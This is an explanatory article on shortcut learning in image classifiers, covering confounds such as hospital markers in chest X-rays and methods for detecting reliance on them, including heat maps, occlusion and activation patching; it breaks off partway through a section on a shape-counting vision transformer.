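# Detecting Shortcuts in Image Classifiers with Activation Patching

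## What is a shortcut, and why does test accuracy miss it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network on many labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This procedure doesn't specify which part of the image the network should use. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network can lower its error by responding to grass, and it may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

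Activation patching is one way to check whether a network relies on a shortcut. A researcher runs the network on two images, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the copied values carried information that the output depended on.

### Shortcuts, confounds and artefacts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the designers did not mean the classifier to use. The *intended feature* is the one they did mean it to use, such as the lesion itself in a photograph of skin. A *confound* is a property of the data that correlates with the label for reasons outside the task. If a clinic photographs suspicious moles with a ruler beside them and harmless ones without, the ruler is a confound whether or not a network uses it, and it becomes a shortcut once a network does. The ruler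 is also an *acquisition artefact*, a trace of how someone took or processed the image, as are scanner noise and the letters that mark a patient's left side on an X-ray. *Cue* is a neutral term for any visual element, intended or not, whose influence on the output someone is testing.

Researchers don't agree on what to call shortcuts or how to define them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. One name, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, defines a shortcut as a feature that predicts the label in training but not once conditions change. Medicine needs a broader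 definition, because a cue can predict the label in every hospital and still be a poor basis for a diagnosis.

Correlation, representation and reliance are easy to confuse. A cue is correlated with the label if the two tend to appear together in the data, which anyone can check by counting images. The network represents the cue if a second, small classifier could detect it from the network's internal values. The network relies on the cue if its output would change when the cue changed and everything else stayed the same. Correlation does not guarantee representation, and a network can represent a ruler in the image without its diagnosis depending on it. Testing reliance directly requires an intervention on the image or inside the network.

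### Pneumonia, and the hospital in the X-ray

The best-known medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether a classifier trained on one hospital's chest X-rays would work on another's. The study used 158,323 frontal X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Part of the gap was real, since most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which are used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Part of it was probably due to labelling, since Mount Sinai reports were labelled positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

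The team took DenseNet-121, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained it further on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They held out a fifth of the patients at each of those two sites for testing, and for pneumonia they used the Indiana X-rays only as an external test. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

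| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer who pooled the data from NIH and Mount Sinai and tested in the usual way would have reported an AUC of 0.931, but the network scored only 0.815 at a new hospital. It also scored only 0.733 within NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai, so it was not very good at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from those without it at either hospital. The pooled AUC was higher because it included comparisons across hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the pairs that make up the pooled AUC, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and ranking the images by hospital gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues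 found that ranking by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

The team trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view was a strong clue, but the network did not need it. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and for NIH images, an average of 36 of these were each enough for it to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This shows that the images contain information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

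In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 on the training hospitals and 0.683 at Indiana. The better the hospital predicted the disease, the more the network appeared to exploit it. The rise on the training hospitals is well supported, but the fall at Indiana is less certain because that set contained only 39 pneumonia images and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The study also did not test whether removing a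 hospital's marks from an X-ray lowered its pneumonia score, so it could not identify which marks mattered.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% among the ward X-rays and 32.8% among the emergency ones. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only after inspecting images by hand.

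Zech's blog post about the same research, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, examines cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Heat maps, which score each region of an image by its estimated importance to a prediction, gave high values to the heart, but also to the word PORTABLE printed on one film and to its side marker. On an X-ray from a regular machine, the area around the side marker counted against cardiomegaly. The likely explanation is that patients who need a portable X-ray are sicker. The NIH data did not record which machine took each image, so Zech could not measure how strongly portable X-rays were associated with disease, and a heat map is weaker evidence than an intervention. Still, the example shows a limit of testing at outside hospitals. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients, so this cue would probably still work at a new hospital,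 and the test there would not reveal the shortcut.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing. Delzer and Bender point out that these images usually contain the same misleading correlations as the training images, so a classifier that depends on a shortcut keeps scoring well during model selection and final evaluation. In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 photographs of moles, half of them malignant, and a ruler appears in 95% of the malignant pictures and 5% of the benign ones.

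| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler present | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Malignant, no ruler | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Benign, ruler present | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| Benign, no ruler | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| All images | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 96.5%, but it misses most of the cancers photographed without a ruler. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%. A rule based only on the ruler, answering "malignant" whenever one was present, would score 95% on this test. A classifier that did not use rulers and was 92% accurate in every group would score 92%. The classifier that does not use rulers is the only one of the three a doctor should want, but it ranks last by average accuracy.

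To measure worst-group accuracy, somebody must already suspect the ruler and label every test image for whether it contains one. The estimate is also imprecise because the groups that matter are small. With 25 images, the standard error on that 40% is about ten percentage points. Worst-group accuracy can show that the classifier does badly on a group, but not where in the network the cause lies.

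### Waterbirds and UrbanCars

To study shortcuts in a controlled way, researchers build data sets with a misleading cue they added themselves. The standard one is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds appear in a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each combination of bird and background by its share of the training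 set.

With standard training, a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing would get 50%. It had classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 rare ones. These rare examples had not forced it to rely on the bird, because a network with enough capacity can memorise a few dozen exceptions and keep using the background for the rest. Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the training recipe, so comparing it across papers is risky. The same network got 6.7% on the worst group when training stopped after one pass through the data, while Alavi reports 74.1% for standard training with other settings.

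Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real images tend to contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset with two. The classifier labels each car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a pickup truck. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the car type in 95% of training images, independently of each other. The two car types, two background types and two object types form eight groups. Both cues match the car in 90.25% of training images and both mismatch it in 0.25%, or about ten of the 4,000 images in each class.

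The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports 97.6% accuracy under standard training when the test images are weighted to the training proportions. Accuracy falls by 15.3 points when only the background is wrong for the car, by 11.2 points when only the accompanying object is wrong, and by 69.2 points when both are, which is far more than the two separate losses combined. Alavi offers a simple account, in which the intended feature and each shortcut add a fixed amount for or against the correct class, and the answer is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car contributes 3 and each cue 2. With one cue wrong, the total is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and the answer is still right. With both wrong, it is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong. An experimenter who changes one cue at a time can therefore underestimate how much the network depends on it, because the other cue can keep the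 answer right.

Both data sets suit activation patching because the experimenter knows which pixels belong to the cue and can rebuild the picture without them. Wang and Lu (2026) chose the data sets for this reason in *Inference Dynamics*.

### Inside an image classifier

A classifier network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output and passes them on. The intermediate numbers that a layer produces for a given image are its *activations*. The final layer produces one number per class, the *class score* or logit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

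Class scores are more sensitive than labels because, as Wang and Lu note, a cue can shift a score substantially without changing the predicted class. Alavi observed this in a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs that contained eight planted shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the label, since the other seven together had more influence on it. A test based on label changes found no shortcuts in three of five training runs. A test based on score changes found all eight.

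Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Later layers apply new filters to these maps, and the grids become coarser. In Zech and colleagues' network, an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels became a grid of 7 by 7. Each position in that grid corresponds to a block of the image 32 pixels wide, but its values also depend on the area around that block because filtering mixes in neighbouring positions. These networks typically average each final map over the whole grid and compute the class scores from those averages.

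A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into small squares, often 16 pixels wide, and turning each into a list of numbers called an *image token*. With 16-pixel squares, a 224 × 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The layers then exchange information between tokens through *attention*. For each token, the network computes a weight for every token in the image and mixes in their contents according to those weights. Information can therefore cross the whole image in one layer, whereas a convolutional network with small filters needs many. Many vision transformers also have a *class token*, an extra vector that starts the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any particular place in it. The class token gathers information from the image tokens through attention, and the network computes the class scores from it at the end.

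Convolutional networks and vision transformers may differ in how readily they take shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) added a white 4-by-4-pixel square to the images in four datasets of small images, with the square's position revealing the class. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the square and much lower without it, and it fell more for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. However, the square predicted the label perfectly, so the networks could fit the training data without learning anything else. The ranking may not hold for large pretrained models on ordinary photographs.

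## How well do heat maps and occlusion tests reveal shortcuts?

The most direct way to find out which part of an image a classifier uses is *occlusion*, which means covering a part and running the classifier again. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus did this systematically for convolutional networks, covering one section of the image after another with a grey box and recording how the predicted probabilities changed. If covering the ruler beside a mole lowers the "malignant" score from 5 to 2, the ruler's region gets a value of 3. Colouring each region by its value produces a heat map.

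Occlusion is an intervention, but it needs a separate run for every region, and the result depends on what the experimenter replaces the region with. Most other heat maps take less computation. They use values from inside the network as it processes the unaltered image.

### What each heat map measures

The simplest of these maps shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. This gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes very slightly.

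*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies gradients to a convolutional network's feature maps, usually the last ones. For each feature map *k*, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in the map, which gives a weight α<sub>k</sub>. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

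L(i, j) = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> A<sub>k</sub>(i, j))

Here A<sub>k</sub>(i, j) is the value of feature map *k* at position (i, j). Suppose one map responds to rulers, with a weight of 2 and a value of 3 at some position, and another responds to dark pigment, with a weight of 1 and a value of 2. That position scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The software then stretches the coarse grid of scores, often 7 by 7, over the image.

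In a network that averages its final feature maps and computes the class scores directly from the averages, these totals (before negative ones are set to zero) are each position's share of the class score. But the values at a position also depend on the surrounding image, so its share is not how much the score would drop if the pixels beneath it were removed.

*Relevance propagation* starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the shares reach the pixels. The resulting map shows how much of the score is credited to each pixel. Cues that occupy the same place are hard to tell apart on this map. Delzer and Bender point out that a background's texture and colour cast cover the same pixels, so a person looking at the map can't tell which one mattered. They describe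 SpRAy, a technique that clusters many images by their relevance patterns. It can use patterns from deeper layers, where such cues are easier to separate.

*Attention maps* are specific to transformers. They usually display the weights with which the class token takes in the contents of each image token.

Gradients and attention weights don't measure how much the score would change if a region were removed. Suppose a ruler adds 4 points to the "malignant" score, even when it is faint. In a photograph with a clear ruler, making the ruler slightly fainter changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but removing the ruler would lower the score by 4 points. Attention weights can overstate or understate the ruler's effect. A large weight on the ruler's token means that the class token took in much of that token's content at that layer, but later layers may not use it. A small weight doesn't rule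 out an effect, because earlier layers may already have copied information about the ruler into other tokens.

### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

The main negative result on whether heat maps help in practice comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In some training sets, they planted a signal in the images of a single class, either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

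To test which networks relied on the signal, the team then added it to images that each network had assigned to other classes and counted how many the network reassigned to the signal's class. They called a network "spurious" if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and "normal" if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every signal and class. The text below uses "reliant" instead of "spurious" and keeps "normal".

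They tested four kinds of heat map, all based on gradients. Besides the plain gradient, they used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image; Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. To score a map, they compared it with an ideal map that marked only the planted signal. The similarity measure gives 1 for identical pictures. By the team's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

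| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: reliant network's map and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: normal network's map and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: reliant and normal networks' maps, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: reliant network's map and the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

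When the tag was in the image, the maps highlighted it fairly well, with similarity to the ideal map ranging from 0.47 to 0.88 across all three tasks. For the blurred background, similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, so even someone who suspected the blur would have learned little from the maps.

The heat maps also commonly gave false alarms. When the team showed tagged images to normal networks, the maps still highlighted the tag, even though adding it hardly ever changed those networks' answers. On dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for normal networks (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71). A bright tag on a heat map is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the tag, at least for these methods.

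The table's third row concerns an auditor who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this auditor. The values of 0.35 to 0.39 support this less directly than the conclusion suggests, because they mean that the reliant and normal networks produced rather different maps. But an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison, and nothing in a map of an untagged image points to a tag.

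The study also covered two kinds of explanation that are not heat maps. One is TCAV, a concept test, which uses example images that share a concept, such as a tag, to train a linear classifier to recognise that concept from the network's activations. The classifier defines a direction for the concept, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to changes in that direction. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it did poorly on the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish networks that relied on a shortcut from normal ones because the results were too similar.

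The other kind, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a test image. When the network relied on the planted signal and the test image contained it, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. To find the shortcut this way, someone again has to choose a test image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images share.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading signals. The median ratings were:

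| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Reliant, no warning | Reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who received no warning, those who saw any explanation rated the reliant classifiers one point lower than those who saw only predictions. Their rating of 3 was still not a rejection, and seeing influential training images lowered ratings of normal classifiers just as much. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the reliant classifiers.

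The study did not include occlusion, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation or attention maps, so its numbers don't necessarily apply to them. But all of these methods have the same difficulty when the cue is missing from the inspected images.

### Is the information there but invisible?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the earlier study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, first challenging its measurements. Using simple pictures of shapes, they tested the study's three main measures on pure noise in place of heat maps. The noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996, and ideal maps scored between 0.990 and 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the measure seems to behave very differently across settings. The contrast between tag and blur within one study is therefore more trustworthy than any single value.

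Cardozo and colleagues then replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. The classifier learned to tell from a heat map whether a network relied on the signal, using maps from 70 networks of each kind. They tested it on maps from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right half the time.

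With Integrated Gradients maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one data set of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on another. On the second data set, it did almost as well with signal-free images from unrelated classes, though the researchers could see nothing wrong in those images' maps.

So heat maps can contain information about a shortcut even when people don't notice it, but this does not give an auditor a way to find an unknown shortcut. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks whose reliance on that signal they had arranged, and all the images were simple synthetic shapes. An auditor examining a hospital's single pneumonia network has no such collection.

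Heat maps have also revealed visible cues in later work. *H-Sets* (2026) introduces a heat map based on interactions between groups of pixels and tests it on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small decoy square added to each image. The map marked the square rather than the digit. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' finding for the tag, since the square is compact, easy to see and present in the image being inspected.

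### Looking for the shortcut in the training images

A heat map of a test image cannot mark a cue that isn't in the image, even when the cue's absence caused the mistake. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrated this with photographs of sheep and cows by adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep, but not to the test images. The network came to depend on the square and often labelled sheep as cows when it was missing. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint that the network depended on the square.

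Their alternative, *training feature attribution*, looks for the responsible regions in the training images. Every image has a direction in which the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have to move to reduce the error on that image. The method compares the direction for a test image with the direction for a training image:

S = cos(∇<sub>θ</sub>L(test image), ∇<sub>θ</sub>L(training image))

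L is the error, θ stands for the parameters, and ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the gradient with respect to them. If S is close to 1, a small training step that reduces the error on one image also reduces it on the other. If S is negative, the step increases the error on the other image. The heat map shows how S changes with each pixel of the training image. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

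Bacha and George studied how the result depends on the strength of the shortcut, using dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, a data set of very small colour photographs. They put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some of the dog training images, varying the share of dog images with the square across 17 values between 0% and 100%. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for each value, then tested it on dogs without the square and ships with it.

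As the square became more common among the training dogs, the networks soon began to label ships with the square as dogs, because no training ship had one. They continued to recognise dogs without the square until almost every training dog had it. Over a wide range of frequencies, accuracy on dogs without the square would therefore have shown little sign of the shortcut, whereas adding the square to a ship revealed it immediately.

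The heat maps followed the same trend. For five ships with the square at each proportion, the researchers took the ten training images that most opposed the correct answer and counted how many of the top 10% of pixels lay inside the square. That share rose as the square became more common. The sample is small, and because the researchers chose test images that contained the square, this part of the experiment confirmed a known shortcut. The sheep example is closer to a real search because it starts from an unexplained mistake, but it is a single case.

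The method also relies on gradients, so its results need to be checked by intervention. Bacha and George kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that scored highest, replaced the rest with average values, and trained the network for one more step on the result. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the error on the test image fell by an average of 0.078, while keeping a random 20% of the pixels raised it by 0.083. The highlighted pixels mattered for learning, but their advantage over random pixels shrank as the researchers kept more of the image, and at 70% it was no longer distinguishable from chance.

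### When covering a region misleads

Occlusion avoids the problem with gradients because it measures an actual change in output. But the output may change because the network has lost whatever was in the region, or because it has received a grey or black box that it never saw in training. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) give this as their reason for not using grey boxes in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*.

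In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-by-16-pixel squares from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. When they blacked out squares in a picture of a flatworm, a ResNet-50 classifier labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Across many images, its answers shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its answers had little connection with the original content.

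This undermines methods that depend on covering regions, such as LIME, which covers many combinations of regions and estimates from the results how much each region contributes. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours, the regions it ranked highest agreed across colours barely more than random choices would. They also tried the usual check on a heat map, blacking out its top regions to see how quickly the prediction changes. Blacking out random regions changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as blacking out the ones LIME had picked.

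One remedy is *inpainting*, in which a second network replaces a region with plausible content, such as skin where a coloured chart had been. As a control, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random regions in images that had no chart and checked whether the classifier's output stayed about the same. If it doesn't, the filling itself is affecting the result.

Another fix is to train the network on images with missing squares. This largely solved the problem for the ResNet in Jain and colleagues' tests, but it produces a different network, which may not have the same shortcuts as the original.

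Vision transformers offer a simpler option. They process an image as a set of tokens, so an experimenter can drop a region's tokens before the first layer without replacing them. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, it usually kept its original answer even after losing large parts of the image, or switched to a related one, such as sea slug for the flatworm. Removing LIME's top regions now changed the predictions faster than removing random ones. Training the transformer with missing tokens made little difference, which suggests that it could already handle the gaps. Unfamiliar inputs therefore do cause fewer problems for transformers, provided the experimenter drops the tokens.

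Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, searched for shortcuts by dropping each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and recording how much the probability of the correct class fell. Human annotators had drawn a box around the object in each image. The researchers divided the largest fall from a token outside the box by the largest fall from a token inside it, so a ratio above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box. In some ImageNet photographs with high ratios, the influential tokens covered a watermark.

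A high ratio is a reason to look at an image, but it doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. Ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars had some of the highest average ratios. Such objects can be so small that the network has little information besides their surroundings. In some other classes, the annotators' boxes missed part of the object. Kang and colleagues did not check the ratios against images with known shortcuts.

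Dropping tokens doesn't solve the problem of redundant evidence. Suppose an X-ray carries both the word PORTABLE and a distinctive side marker, and a disease score rises by 3 points whether one or both are present. Removing either cue alone leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there, while removing both lowers it by 3. A test that removes one region at a time would therefore give each cue a value of zero.

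Real images can be far more redundant than this. In Zech and colleagues' hospital-identification test, most regions of a typical NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering any one of them would leave many others. A watermark that spans several tokens poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

Testing combinations of tokens quickly takes a lot of compute, since 196 tokens form 19,110 pairs alone. An experimenter who already suspects a particular cue can remove all of it at once, but one searching for unknown shortcuts doesn't know which tokens to remove together.

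## How does activation patching work in an image classifier?

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. A researcher can use it to find where in the network a ruler in the image affects the diagnosis. Occlusion can show only that the ruler affects it.

### Where the method comes from

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, salt may cause strokes partly by raising blood pressure. Nobody can give a patient exactly the blood pressure they would have had on a different diet, so statisticians estimate the share of the effect that passes through blood pressure. With a neural network, a researcher can make the equivalent change exactly, by overwriting an activation with the value it takes when the network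 processes a different input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines activation patching in these terms.

Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to language models in 2020. Geiger and colleagues developed *interchange interventions*, which swap activations between runs to test whether a network computes its answer the same way as a simpler causal model. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing* to find where a language model retrieves facts. They added random noise to the model's representation of a sentence's subject so that it no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats all of these as variants of activation patching or other names for it.

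*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. These prompts differ only in the landmark's name. Making two photographs that differ only in whether a ruler is present takes much more work, and this difficulty causes many of the problems with using the method on images.

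### The procedure

A basic experiment has six steps:

1. Choose an image that contains the cue and prepare a *comparison image*, ideally identical except that the cue is missing.
2. Run the network on both images. Store the two outputs and the activations at every layer of interest.
3. Choose a layer and a set of activations within it, such as the image tokens that cover the ruler.
4. Run the network on one of the two images again. At the chosen layer, overwrite the chosen activations with the stored ones from the other image, and leave the rest alone.
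5. Let the remaining layers compute an output from this mixture, and compare it with the two outputs from step 2.
6. Repeat with other layers or other sets of activations, starting from the unmodified runs each time.

The run that supplies the activations is the *source run*, and the run that receives them is the *target run*. In symbols, the patched layer is

h<sub>patched</sub> = (1 − M) · h<sub>target</sub> + M · h<sub>source</sub>

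where h stands for the layer's activations and M is a mask with the value 1 at the chosen positions and 0 everywhere else. The network's parameters stay the same throughout.

The sixth step keeps the results for different layers separate. Wang and Lu patch each layer on its own, so their result for layer 8 does not include the effects of an earlier patch at layer 7. This also saves computation, because the activations before the patched layer are already stored and each patch needs only a partial run from that layer onwards. Wang and Lu patch at 17 points in ResNet-50 and at 13 points in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers that divides each image into 16-pixel squares. Testing one cue in one image at every point therefore takes less computation than 19 full runs of ResNet-50 or 15 of ViT-B/16, including the two runs that supply the activations.

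Two checks can catch programming errors. If the source and target images are the same, patching must not change the output. If the researcher replaces everything at a layer, the output must match the source run's exactly, because the remaining layers receive the same input as in that run. For the same reason, replacing a whole layer doesn't show where in that layer the cue's influence lies.

### Measuring the change

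The *total effect* of a cue is the change in the output when the cue disappears from the image itself:

total effect = s(original image) − s(comparison image)

Here s is a score computed from the network's output. The *normalised patch effect* expresses the result of a patch as a share of this change:

patch effect = (s<sub>patched</sub> − s<sub>target</sub>) / (s<sub>source</sub> − s<sub>target</sub>)

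An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the target run's score, and an effect of 1 means that it moved the score all the way to the source run's. An effect above 1 means that the patch pushed the score further than changing the whole image did, and a negative effect means that it pushed the score in the opposite direction. Wang and Lu keep these values in their analysis because rounding them to 0 or 1 would hide that the patch did something unexpected.

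The ratio becomes unreliable when the total effect is small. If removing a cue changes the score by only 0.1, an accidental shift of 0.05 counts as half the effect. Wang and Lu therefore keep only pairs of images in which removing the cue lowers the predicted class's score by at least 0.5. This filter makes the ratios more stable, but it also discards every pair in which the cue made little difference or lowered that score. The remaining pairs can show how an influential cue's effect passes through the network, but not how often the network relies on the cue. Estimating that requires the total effects for all the pairs, including the discarded ones.

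The choice of score matters too. Wang and Lu use the score of the class the network predicted for the original image. Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between two scores, such as "malignant" minus "benign". Adding the same number to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the "malignant" score can rise without making that answer any more likely. Subtracting one score from the other removes any change they share. In a classifier with many classes, the researcher has to choose which other class's score to subtract, and the result may depend on that choice.

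Probabilities are easier to understand than score differences, but they hide changes in the scores when the network is confident. Suppose a cue in a two-class classifier raises the score for "malignant" by 2.5 relative to the other class. If the difference between the scores rises from 0.5 to 3.0, the probability of "malignant" rises from 62% to 95%. If the difference rises from 5.5 to 8.0, the probability rises only from 99.6% to 99.97%. Zhang and Nanda also found that researchers who measure probabilities can miss parts of a network that work against the correct answer.

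### Which activations to replace

To patch a ruler, a researcher first has to find the activations that correspond to its location in the image. In a vision transformer, Wang and Lu include an image token if the cue covers at least a quarter of the token's 16-by-16-pixel square, or 64 of its 256 pixels. For a convolutional network, they shrink the cue's outline to the size of the feature maps and apply the same threshold to each position in the grid.

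This can fail for thin objects in late convolutional layers. Suppose a ruler is a vertical strip 6 pixels wide. In a 7 by 7 grid, each position corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide, so the ruler covers at most 19% of any block and no position reaches the threshold. Wang and Lu leave such layers out of the results. Recording an effect of zero would be wrong, since nothing was replaced.

After several layers of attention, the ruler's tokens also contain information about the rest of the photograph, and other tokens contain information about the ruler. Patching replaces all the information at the chosen positions. This is another reason to use a closely matched comparison image. If the rest of the photograph is the same, the replacement activations contain much the same information about it.

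Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much the layer and the kind of token matter. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, aligned so that each image square was either completely black or completely empty. They then made a comparison image by removing one shape from an image with two. The network correctly output 2 for the original and 1 for the comparison.

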